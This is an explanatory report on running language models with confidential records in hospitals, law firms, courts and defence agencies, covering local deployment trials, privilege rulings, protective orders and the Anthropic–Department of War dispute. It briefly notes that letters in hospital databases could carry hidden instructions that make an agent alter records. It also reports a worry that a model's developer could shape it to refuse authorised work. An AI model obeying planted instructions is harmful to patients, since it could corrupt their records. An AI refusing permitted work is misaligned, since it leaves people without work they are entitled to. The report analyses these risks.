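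Twenty-two radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the system for a week in July 2025. They could use ten ready-made prompts as they wished, for tasks such as correcting a report, translating it or drafting its conclusion. Afterwards they rated the results from 0 to 10 and reported any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected.

Translation received a median quality score of 9.5, correction of grammar and style received 8.5, and drafted conclusions received only 6. Of the 16 radiologists who used the model to draft conclusions, three reported at least one critical error, and two of those three reported more than one. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer when it reworks existing text than when it writes something new.

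The error counts support that conclusion only weakly. In two tasks that start from an existing text, some radiologists also saw critical errors. They included two of the 18 who asked for corrections to a report and one of the five who had the model rearrange a CT report into a standard format. The high score for translation is based on error reports from only two people. The radiologists also judged the errors themselves, and no independent panel checked for ones they had missed. The trial did not compare the local model with a hosted one, so it cannot show whether local deployment reduced accuracy.

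Its evidence on security is also limited. The system passed all its automated tests, and the monitor recorded no forbidden connections during the week. But these were the team's own tests, and a week without forbidden connections is little evidence that the system would withstand a skilled attacker.

The hospital now offers the system as a permanent service to its more than 10,000 employees, but the trial gives little idea of how it would perform if many of them used it. In the busiest hour, the radiologists made 40 requests, with no more than two running at once. The model typically took about three seconds to begin an answer and then produced around 25 tokens per second. The team expects newer, smaller models to run faster on the same machine.

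### Leaks from a local system

The Bonn team warns that running a model locally does not by itself make records safe. A software flaw or a wrong setting can still expose them, and the hospital has to protect the chat histories, prompts and logs that the system creates.

Bonn's firewall does little to prevent leaks by people who are allowed to log in. *SoK* (Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of privacy risks when healthcare organisations use language models, describes several ways records leak from inside a hospital. Nurses and doctors export notes for a shift handover and share them informally. Engineers leave patients' names in the logs they use to trace faults. Administrators can open backups, and a carelessly set permission can expose a shared folder to the whole staff. The survey doesn't measure how often these things happen, but all of them can happen in a hospital that never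 sends a record to an AI company.

A local model could make some of these leaks worse. If a hospital connects it to the full record system through a single account with broad access, a receptionist might be able to ask it about a colleague's psychiatric history. The system should instead check the user's permissions and give the model only the records that user may open. The hospital should also log who asked about which patient, as many already do for their record systems, and restrict access to that log.

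The Bonn team plans to run agents on the same isolated system. It argues that an agent that reads only the hospital's own databases is less exposed to malicious instructions because it works with trusted data. But hospital databases also contain letters from other clinics and messages from patients, and anyone who writes one could hide an instruction in it. The firewall would stop an agent that followed such an instruction from sending records to the internet, but not from altering them if the hospital had let it edit them.

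### How local and hosted models compare on clinical text

For a narrow task, a hospital that keeps its records on site can find a model good enough to run there. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had models read radiologists' reports of head scans and label any bleeding in the brain as new, intermediate, old, or a mixture of old and new. Researchers need such labels to find suitable patients and to check software that reads the scans.

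The team at Emory University compared GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, with Google's open-weight Gemma-3-12B on 100 reports labelled by three senior radiologists. The team measured each model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and wrong labels, averaged over the four categories. GPT-4o scored 0.850 and the unmodified Gemma scored 0.667. After further training on 2,000 real reports, Gemma scored 0.845, and the remaining difference from GPT-4o could easily be due to chance.

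Training took 1 hour 39 minutes on a single Nvidia L40S processor with 48 GB of memory. The team estimates that a 24 GB consumer graphics card could handle both training and use, at a much lower cost per report than GPT-4o.

The result has limits. Only five of the test reports described intermediate bleeding and six described old bleeding, so a few different answers would have changed the average considerably. All the reports came from one institution. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current hosted models are much stronger, though they may have little room to improve on a task this simple. A model that matches GPT-4o here may not match it on harder work, such as drafting a conclusion from a radiologist's findings.

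The local model also depended on GPT-4o, which had labeled the 2,000 training reports after the team de-identified them and sent them to OpenAI. The local model therefore learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes, and the patients' privacy depended on how well the de-identification had worked. The team also tried training on invented reports, but Gemma then scored only 0.645, slightly worse than with no extra training. A hospital that cannot send out even de-identified reports would need its own staff, or a larger local model, to label real ones.

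Chuang and colleagues kept the whole process on site. They tested small open-weight models on extracting 19 kinds of information, such as diagnoses and treatments, from dental notes. After further training on 200 notes labelled by dentists, the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, reached an F1 of 0.864 across all items in 1,000 other notes. This shows that a small model can be useful, but the study didn't include a hosted model, so it doesn't show what the institution gave up by not using one.

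Open-weight models did worse in the Texas de-identification study, especially those small enough for a modest hospital server. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B often cut its output short and found fewer identifiers than Stanford's older tool. With the basic prompt, about four in five of the passages that the larger GPT-oss-120B removed were not identifiers, compared with about one in eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V3.2, which needs far larger machines, found more identifiers than Sonnet but wrongly removed over three times as many passages.

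Palacios and colleagues ran every model on Amazon's cloud, so a model installed at a hospital might behave somewhat differently. They had also developed their prompts by studying Sonnet's errors, which gave Sonnet an advantage. Adding examples of text to leave alone narrowed the gap considerably, and more than nine in ten of GPT-oss-120B's removals were then correct. A hospital that tests a local model with a prompt written for a hosted one may therefore reject the local model too soon.

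Public rankings are a poor guide for choosing a model. On the dental notes, Chuang and colleagues found that a short trial of the task itself predicted a model's results better than its place on general leaderboards. A hospital can run such a trial on a few hundred of its own notes and have its clinicians mark the answers. If its policy allows a BAA, it should include a hosted model in the trial to measure how much accuracy it would lose by keeping the records on site.

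## Courts and lawyers: privilege, sealed material and evidence

The law still protects records that a hospital sends to an AI provider under a proper agreement. Lawyers have an extra problem, because showing a document to an outsider can end the legal protection that kept it from their opponents.

### What lawyers and courts have to keep secret

Lawyer-client privilege lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer secret even when a court could otherwise force their disclosure. A client who shares those discussions with someone else may lose, or "waive," the privilege.

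Work product is material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on a witness's weak points. US courts protect it so that opponents cannot read each other's strategy. The protection often survives disclosures that would end attorney-client privilege, because many courts treat it as waived only if the disclosure makes an opponent likely to obtain the material.

Before a US civil trial, the parties exchange relevant documents in a process called discovery. These can include trade secrets and personnel files, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see them and for what purpose. The client's permission to use an AI provider is then not enough, because the lawyer is protecting the other side's secrets.

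Courts also have confidential information of their own. A judge may seal part of a case file, closing it to the public, to protect a child or an informant. In many countries judges also deliberate in secret, so that they can change their minds freely and nobody learns the result early. For example, a leaked draft judgment on a merger could move share prices.

### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a US fraud investigation. Although his lawyers had not suggested it, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. In November FBI agents arrested him and searched his home. The material they seized included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

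Heppner's lawyers claimed that the documents were privileged. They said he had entered information he had learned from them, created the documents to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge had ruled.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, decided that neither privilege nor work product protected the disputed material (Rakoff, 2026). He announced the ruling on 10 February and published his reasons a week later. He believed that no US court had faced the question before.

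A communication is privileged only if it is between a client and a lawyer, is confidential, and is made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these requirements. Claude is not a lawyer, and he said that alone defeated the claim.

Rakoff relied heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy in finding that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. In the policy, Anthropic told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. It could also disclose personal data in connection with a legal dispute, even without a subpoena.

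Rakoff added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed into Claude was privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude, just as he would have by sharing it with any other outsider. On that reasoning, a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a chatbot to have it explained could lose protection for the advice in the letter.

Rakoff considered the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it could arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when a lawyer hires one to help with a case. But they had not, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

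The work product claim failed for a similar reason. Heppner had written the documents on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that they did not reflect the defence team's strategy at the time.

### Criticism and conflicting rulings

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree that Heppner should have lost. They point out that he would have had no privilege if he had typed the same questions into Google or discussed them with a knowledgeable friend. They object to the ruling on confidentiality, which Rakoff did not need in order to decide the case.

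Lawyers already keep privileged documents with cloud companies, and the American Bar Association accepts this if the lawyers take reasonable steps to protect the documents. Curl and Kshirsagar write that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so a rule based on the terms could remove protection from almost anything a client writes online. They also cite a 2024 decision in which the appeals court above Rakoff's held that Google's terms had not ended a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in his emails.

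The comparison with cloud storage is convincing for a service that only stores and processes documents. It is weaker for a consumer chatbot whose operator trains models on what users type. Curl and Kshirsagar accept that courts have not yet decided whether such training counts as disclosure.

Curl and Kshirsagar also worry about clients with little money. A client can bring a human interpreter to a meeting with a lawyer and keep the privilege, but legal interpreters cost $50 to $150 an hour. Under Rakoff's reasoning, a client who uses an AI translator instead could lose the privilege because of a privacy policy that few users read. Curl and Kshirsagar want courts to ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer and took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

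Other courts have been more protective of people who use AI to prepare a case. On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a magistrate judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment dispute in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. The defendants wanted records of her use of AI tools, including ChatGPT. The judge refused, holding that AI programs are "tools, not persons" and that using one does not put work product in an opponent's hands. The judge added that ordering disclosure would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment.

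A federal court in Colorado reached a similar result in March in *Morgan v. V2X*, where another plaintiff was representing himself. It reasoned that an opponent was very unlikely to obtain his chats unless a legal process forced their release. Courts have ordered OpenAI to preserve and hand over chat logs, but the Colorado court did not treat the possibility of such an order as a waiver. The plaintiff still had to name the AI tool he had used, because he appeared to have given it the defendant's confidential information.

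*Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026), by the law firm Akin, describes an emerging split between the courts. Differences in the facts of the cases explain much of it. Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers but acted without them. The plaintiffs in Michigan and Colorado represented themselves in civil cases, where the rules protect a party's preparation as well as a lawyer's. Those two rulings concern work product, so they do not help a client who has disclosed privileged advice.

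### Does Heppner require a local model?

If Heppner had run an open-weight model on his own laptop, the FBI could still have found the documents, because it obtained them by searching his home, without asking Anthropic for anything. The first ground for denying privilege would have remained, because a local model, like Claude, is not a lawyer. The work product claim would also have failed, because Heppner would still have been working without his lawyers' direction. *Heppner* therefore does not prove that lawyers need a local AI system, though a company selling such systems could easily present it that way.

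If Heppner had used a local model, he would not have disclosed the material to a third party, and Anthropic's privacy policy would not have counted against him. He could then have argued that the documents were like confidential notes that a client writes for a lawyer. Rakoff rejected that comparison because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude. But Curl and Kshirsagar think he would probably have lost even if he had written the same material on a legal pad and the FBI had seized it before his lawyers saw it.

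His lawyers could have improved his position more by directing the work themselves. They could also have used a business service whose contract forbids training and limits disclosure. Rakoff did not rule on such a service, and his remark about third parties leaves some risk even with a good contract. A firm handling unusually sensitive advice has reason to use a local model to avoid that risk, but the ruling does not require one. The ruling also does not bind other judges, and in it Rakoff himself declined to follow an earlier work product decision from his own district.

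A local model also creates records that an opponent can demand. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California court ordered the plaintiffs to produce the prompts and outputs from an AI investigation that they wanted their witnesses to testify about. According to the law firm Fredrikson, the court kept the order narrow and refused to extend it to material from before the lawsuit. A firm that plans to use a model's analysis as evidence should expect to disclose how it obtained that analysis, even if the model ran locally.

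### What protective orders allow

A protective order can determine the choice of deployment more directly than privilege does, because it specifies what a lawyer may do with particular documents. Judges have started adding terms on AI to these orders, and the terms differ considerably. *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick, reproduces several of them. Michael Berman, a lawyer, covers two more recent orders in a commentary for EDRM, which publishes guidance on electronic evidence.

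| Case | What the order allows | Does a local model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (Minnesota, July 2025) | No generative AI platform for confidential data | Probably not |
| *United States v. Jackson* (Washington State, 2025) | AI tools only if everyone who keeps rights to the data has agreed to be covered by the order | Yes, if no outside company keeps such rights |
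| *Morgan v. V2X* (Colorado, March 2026) | AI tools whose provider has accepted set conditions by contract | It meets the purpose, but the wording assumes a provider |
| *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* (Kansas, March 2026) | Closed tools only, for all discovery material | Yes, but confidential material brings further duties |
| *Litton v. Roblox* (California, May 2026) | No added AI terms; the court's general rules apply | Yes, if the firm follows those rules |
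| *United States v. Hoskins* (Illinois, May 2026) | Any AI tool, but only after notice to the prosecutors and their acknowledgement | Only after that notice |

The *Fiorito* order forbids the parties to upload or otherwise disclose confidential data to any generative AI platform, and gives ChatGPT as an example. It contains no exceptions. A lawyer could argue that a program on the firm's own server is not a "platform" and that using it discloses nothing, but if that reading is wrong, using the program violates the order. It would be safer to ask the court first. Fredrikson notes that a blanket ban is especially burdensome in large cases, where reading and sorting the documents takes most of the time and money.

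In *Morgan*, the court required the provider's contract to bar it from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. The provider may share inputs with third parties only where the service depends on it, and those parties must accept equally strict duties. The provider must also let the customer delete confidential material on request, and the party using the tool must keep written proof of all these terms. The court recognised that this would exclude most free or cheap services, including the standard versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and could disadvantage people without lawyers.

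A business contract can meet the *Morgan* conditions, but a promise of zero data retention may not be enough. A provider that reserves the right to keep flagged content, as Anthropic does, may be unable to delete everything when the customer asks, so a lawyer has to check the contract's exceptions as well as its main promise.

The same order is hard to apply to an open-weight model. When a firm runs the model on its own machines, nobody outside the firm receives the documents, which is the protection the court wanted. But the firm has downloaded the weights under a public licence, so it has no contract in which a provider promises not to train on its inputs. The court rejected the plaintiff's proposal to allow AI in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" because that wording dealt with unauthorised access instead of what providers do with data. A firm planning to use an open-weight model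 should ask the other side to agree in writing that running it on the firm's own machines complies with the order. If the firm installs a closed model on its machines, the developer can sign the promises.

*Jeffries* concerned a proposed class action over environmental damage. The original order let a party use AI on confidential documents if it gave notice, let the other parties object, used a secure environment and deleted the material when the case ended. A party could train a model on the documents only if the model was used solely for that case. At the defendants' request, the court then barred the use of public AI tools on everything exchanged in discovery, confidential or not.

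The judge's main reason was that a party cannot retrieve a document once a provider has trained a model on it. The judge also worried that a provider would accumulate a central store of discovery documents, some of them about critical infrastructure. The first concern depends on the provider's terms, since many business services do not train on customers' inputs. The second applies to any provider that keeps the documents, even if it does not train on them. Using a local model avoids both problems, but the firm must still give notice before using it on confidential documents and delete its own copies afterwards.

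For that deletion, the firm has to find the original files, any search index built from them, saved chats and backups. If it has trained a model on the documents, it has to destroy that version of the model too. The same problem arises if an opponent hands over a privileged document by mistake and asks for it back. Berman asks how a lawyer could return or destroy a document that is already in an AI tool. With a local model, the firm can at least reach every copy if it has kept track of them.

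*Litton* covers 28 related lawsuits in which the plaintiffs claim that video games harmed them. The defendants proposed changes to the court's model protective order, mainly about using confidential information with AI. The magistrate judge refused because a standing order for civil cases already had rules on AI, but left the parties free to ask again later. Those rules require lawyers to obey any protective order when they use AI and to keep records that can prove it. Berman argues that the rules mainly concern documents prepared for the court and may not fully cover material that lawyers analyse privately.

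Lawyers cannot rely on the refusal in *Litton* to upload confidential documents to whichever chatbot they choose. A protective order still limits who may see the material, and an AI provider that stores it may be an unauthorised recipient. A local model avoids adding a recipient, but the firm must still keep the documents from staff who are not authorised to see them.

The criminal case *Hoskins* shows most clearly that local deployment may not be enough. Its order covers AI tools "whether cloud-based or otherwise", so a defence lawyer must identify even a locally run model to the prosecutors, certify that it does not train on the material or expose it to outsiders, and delete everything at the end of the case. The order also defines an AI tool very broadly, as any automated system that uses machine learning or similar techniques to produce predictions or recommendations. This could include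 the ranking feature in ordinary document-review software.

Lawyers usually negotiate a protective order before they ask a judge to sign it, and that negotiation is the best time to address local models. A useful clause would allow a party to run a model on machines it controls, bar outside companies from receiving the documents, and specify what the party must delete when the case ends. Without such a clause, a firm could buy the hardware and then find that the order in its largest case forbids using it.

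### The European bar council's guide

The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) offers European lawyers more general advice in its *technical guide on the use of AI tools and models by lawyers*, published in March 2026. The guide starts from the lawyer's duty to understand the tools they use and compares four types of deployment.

According to the guide, on-premises deployment, which means running the model in the firm's own office, is the most secure choice for confidentiality. It can also bring legal protection, because some countries set extra conditions for searching a lawyer's office, such as court approval or the presence of a bar representative. However, the firm has to pay for the hardware and find people who can secure it.

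A firm can instead put its own servers in a commercial data centre, which supplies space, power and cooling. The firm keeps almost the same control, but data centre staff could tamper with the machines, and the special rules on searching a lawyer's office may not apply there. For a lawyer worried about police searches, the legal uncertainty could outweigh the convenience.

In the third arrangement, the firm runs a model of its choice on machines rented from a cloud company. This costs much less at the start, and the firm can change models when it likes. The text is still readable on the cloud company's machine during processing, so the CCBE goes too far in saying that the firm can keep full control over data processing, including custody of the encryption keys. The CCBE also warns that large cloud companies often refuse to promise to tell a lawyer at once about a search or seizure.

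The last type is a hosted model under the vendor's control. It is the easiest to use and sometimes the only way to get the strongest models. The firm depends on the contract, which it usually cannot negotiate, and the guide advises lawyers to consider whether they could enforce it. It also advises them to check the vendor's acceptable-use rules, which may matter in criminal and human rights cases. For example, a defence lawyer may need help with graphic descriptions of violence that the model refuses to process.

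The guide estimates that the hardware needed to run the most capable models as fast as commercial providers do cost about €6 million in 2025, plus around €50,000 a month for electricity. Buying it would still not give a firm the strongest closed models. The guide's cheaper options are more relevant to a small firm, which does not need a provider's speed or capacity to have a useful local model. Those options use prices from September 2025 and exclude installation and labour.

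| Approximate hardware cost | What the firm could run |
|---|---|
| An existing computer with 16 GB of memory | A model with 14 billion weights, at 2.5 tokens per second |
| €2,000 | Text models with 20 to 40 billion weights, at a comfortable speed |
| €8,000 for a graphics card | OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B |
| €20,000 | GPT-OSS-120B for several people at once, or the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek V3, slowly |
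| At least €150,000 | The largest open-weight models entirely on graphics processors |

The CCBE considers anything below 5 tokens per second too slow for conversation, while 20 is faster than an average lawyer reads. An existing computer could therefore work through a batch of documents overnight but would be frustrating to chat with. Long documents also slow a model down. The guide estimates that a model on the €8,000 card would take about two minutes to read a 100-page bundle of witness statements, and would then probably answer at under 10 tokens per second. It recommends splitting such bundles into pieces and retrieving only the relevant ones, though the model can then miss a contradiction between two statements if the search finds only one of them.

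These prices date quickly. The guide reports that memory prices doubled during 2025, which made local hardware more expensive even as small models improved.

### ChatTF at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court

Switzerland's highest court runs some models itself and sends other work to hosted ones. Its 40 judges and more than 170 clerks handle 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year. In 2025 it introduced ChatTF, an internal alternative to services such as ChatGPT.

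The Swiss Federal Supreme Court already had experience of running AI on its own machines, having used a model since 2021 to check that staff have removed identifying details from judgments before publication. Daniel Brunner, the court's head of IT, explains in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (2026) that data protection ruled out renting computing power from companies such as Google or Amazon, so the court bought two specialised processors to train the model. He also gives a political reason for local AI. A model reflects the values in its training data, and he wants Swiss courts to have models that Switzerland can examine and control.

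ChatTF, used at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, offers open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus. Staff can leave names in the prompts they give these models. They can also use commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but only with anonymised prompts, and the real names are then restored in the answer. According to the court's slides, ChatTF marks a chat in green if the data stays inside the court and in grey if it leaves.

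This lets the court use a stronger hosted model where the text is harmless, but it depends on how well the anonymising works. The court's model for checking judgments found about 92% of the details it was meant to find. That model is a second check on work by people, and anonymising for ChatTF may perform differently. At a similar error rate, though, a long prompt with dozens of names could easily still contain one when it leaves the court.

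Removing names also does little to protect the secrecy of deliberations. If a clerk asks a hosted model to improve an unnamed draft about a well-known dispute, anyone who reads the prompt may recognise the case and see which way the court is leaning. Brunner sets a rule against drafting with ChatTF, which reduces this danger. Staff must also complete training before they can use it, and a legal professional at the court always makes the decision. The rule against drafting seems to have more to do with public trust in the court than with leaks, but it keeps much of the most sensitive text out of the system.

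The court asks staff to mark correct answers with a thumbs up so that it can later adapt the AI to its needs. If it trains a model on those chats, it will have to stop the model from repeating details of one case to a clerk working on another, which could happen even if the data never leaves the building.

The court develops and runs its own IT, an advantage many others lack. In 2024 it spent roughly CHF 8 million on all its IT systems, just under 7% of its budget of almost CHF 115 million. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026) examined ChatTF and the anonymising model together. The auditors mainly asked whether AI made the court more efficient, but they also assessed whether its use was trustworthy and whether other federal courts could benefit. Sharing one system would spread the cost among the courts, but one court's staff would administer the machines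 that hold another court's confidential files.

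## Intelligence and defence agencies: models on classified networks

The Swiss court can send a prompt to a commercial model after replacing the names, but an intelligence agency cannot do this with a secret report, because the report is still secret without them. A client's consent or a provider's signed agreement, which can be enough for a lawyer or a hospital, is not enough for the agency. It has to run the model on a network approved for secret information, which the developer usually cannot access.

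### What the classification rules require

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could be expected to cause. Leaking confidential information could damage national security, leaking secret information could seriously damage it, and leaking top-secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know its contents for their work.

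Computer systems also need approval before they may hold classified material. Agencies keep separate networks for different classification levels, and an official must accredit each system by examining its security and formally accepting the remaining risk. An ordinary commercial data centre has no such accreditation, and most of its staff have no clearance. Zero data retention does not make it acceptable, because even a brief disclosure to an unapproved system breaks the rules.

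An analyst's questions can be as sensitive as the documents. Suppose an analyst asks which ships called at a certain port in the week after a certain meeting. Every fact in the answer may be public, but the question reveals that the agency knows about the meeting. Similarly, under the executive order, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. An agency therefore has to protect its prompts and search histories as carefully as its files.

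An agency also has to protect its secrets from its own staff. Two analysts with the same clearance may each work on an operation that the other is not allowed to know about, so a model they share must not learn from their questions.

### How a closed model gets onto a classified network

The most detailed public account of the process comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, reaches the department. Much of her account relies on a statement by Anthropic's head of public sector business, but the government offered no evidence against it.

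The developer first needs approval as a company. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the department gave it a top-secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. Approvals at one level do not carry over to another. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified work, but these did not cover classified information.

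An agency then has to move the weights onto the classified network, either on approved storage media or through a one-way link that lets data in but not out. Before anyone uses the model, the department and the cloud companies that will host it test it for security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to the department's feedback.

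The model does not change after installation. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a complete replacement and repeat the testing. Staff on a classified network may therefore use an older model than the public does.

### Who runs the machines and what the developer sees

Microsoft announced in May 2024 that, after 18 months of work, it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a top-secret government cloud with no internet connection. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service. GPT-4 could read the files analysts gave it but did not learn from them, so one analyst's question could not appear in another's answer.

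Google sells a version of its cloud that customers install in their own data centres and run without any connection to Google. In April 2025, Google announced that the US government had authorised this product for secret and top-secret work, and that the product would offer Gemini models. The customer, a contractor or Google can operate the machines, so an agency that doesn't want Google to have access has to choose another operator.

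| Deployment | Who runs the machines | Main safeguards | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Microsoft's top-secret cloud (2024) | Microsoft | The model's training; Microsoft published little about its filters | Nothing automatically, since the network is isolated |
| Claude Gov (since March 2025) | Cloud companies and defence contractors | The model's training; a monitor that scores prompts but cannot block them; contract terms | No prompts and no scores |
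| Gemini on Google's isolated cloud (2025) | The customer, a contractor or Google | The model's training and whatever filters the operator runs | Nothing automatically; more if Google's staff operate it |
| OpenAI's agreement with the department (2026) | A cloud company, with OpenAI running the safety software | The model's training; safety classifiers; contract terms | Whatever its cleared staff and classifiers may examine |

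OpenAI made its agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026, the same day the department broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out terms that leave the developer with much more control. The models run only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs and updates the safety classifiers, and it refuses to supply models without safety training. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI says these terms let it verify independently that the department respects its limits.

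The choice of cloud to host the models was unsettled at first. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that OpenAI's models were not yet on the Amazon cloud the government used.

OpenAI's claim about verification depends more on people than on software. When a classifier flags a secret prompt, only someone with the right clearance and a need to know may read it. OpenAI did not say how many such people it would have, which prompts they could open, or what they could tell colleagues outside. If they can read only a few prompts, they could miss a pattern of misuse that the classifiers do not recognise.

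The contract is also weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. OpenAI says its models must not direct autonomous weapons, but the clause it published forbids this only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limits. But in the published clauses, only the directive on autonomous weapons is tied to a dated version.

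On 2 March OpenAI added language barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That month, therefore, the best-documented case of a developer keeping its safeguards on a classified network did not cover the military's own intelligence agencies.

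### The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits

Anthropic's terms for the department were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed staff to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic said that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without people.

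In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without its usage limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label, which he made formal on 3 March.

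The government's reasons changed during the case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, first wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic said the system made this impossible, and the department stopped relying on the argument. It argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into the next version before delivering it.

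The department also objected to any company having a say over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier with such control creates uncertainty in operations. This is the department's best argument, because a commander cannot plan around a tool whose supplier might refuse a request. But it is an argument for buying from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that the department could do that. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help with the move.

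Anthropic argued that the label punished it for speaking publicly, and that the department had no evidence it would sabotage anything. The government's conduct helped Anthropic's case. The day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model, although the NSA is part of the department that had called the company an unacceptable risk.

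The department had used two laws, so two courts heard the case. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the first law concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining justification was that it did not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this distrust was based mainly on the company's public criticism.

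A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Claude's exclusion under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government supply chains. Two of the three judges held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop the model doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

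Katsas had explained part of his thinking at the hearing in May, when he said it hardly mattered whether the installed model was safe, because the department would need a new one within months and it would be totally different, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, called the department's action "a spectacular overreach".

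Katsas was right that each replacement gives a developer a new chance to change the model's behaviour, and testing cannot rule out a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But OpenAI and Google could also change their models this way, so the risk does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, when Congress's words point to different threats.

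On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). While the ruling stands, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

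Removing it has taken longer than the 180 days that the department's chief information officer gave its offices in early March. After that deadline had passed, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish the classified part within weeks. The delay was partly legal, because Lin's court had blocked some of the government's measures in the meantime. Still, an agency that relies on one closed model should have a second one accredited before it needs to switch.

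### Enforcing terms without seeing the prompts

Because Claude ran in isolation from Anthropic, the company could neither interfere with the model nor enforce its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual. If an office had used Claude to sift through Americans' messages, Anthropic would not have found out unless someone told it.

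Asking questions was also risky for Anthropic. One of its executives asked a defence contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's evidence does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a threat. If a developer cannot see how a customer uses its model and cannot safely ask, it has to rely on what the customer chooses to tell it.

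A developer that does learn of a breach has few remedies. OpenAI says it could end its contract. But a model like Claude Gov would keep working on the classified network even then, because its developer cannot switch it off. The developer can refuse to supply the next version, which matters more as the installed one ages. However, the customer is also the government, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

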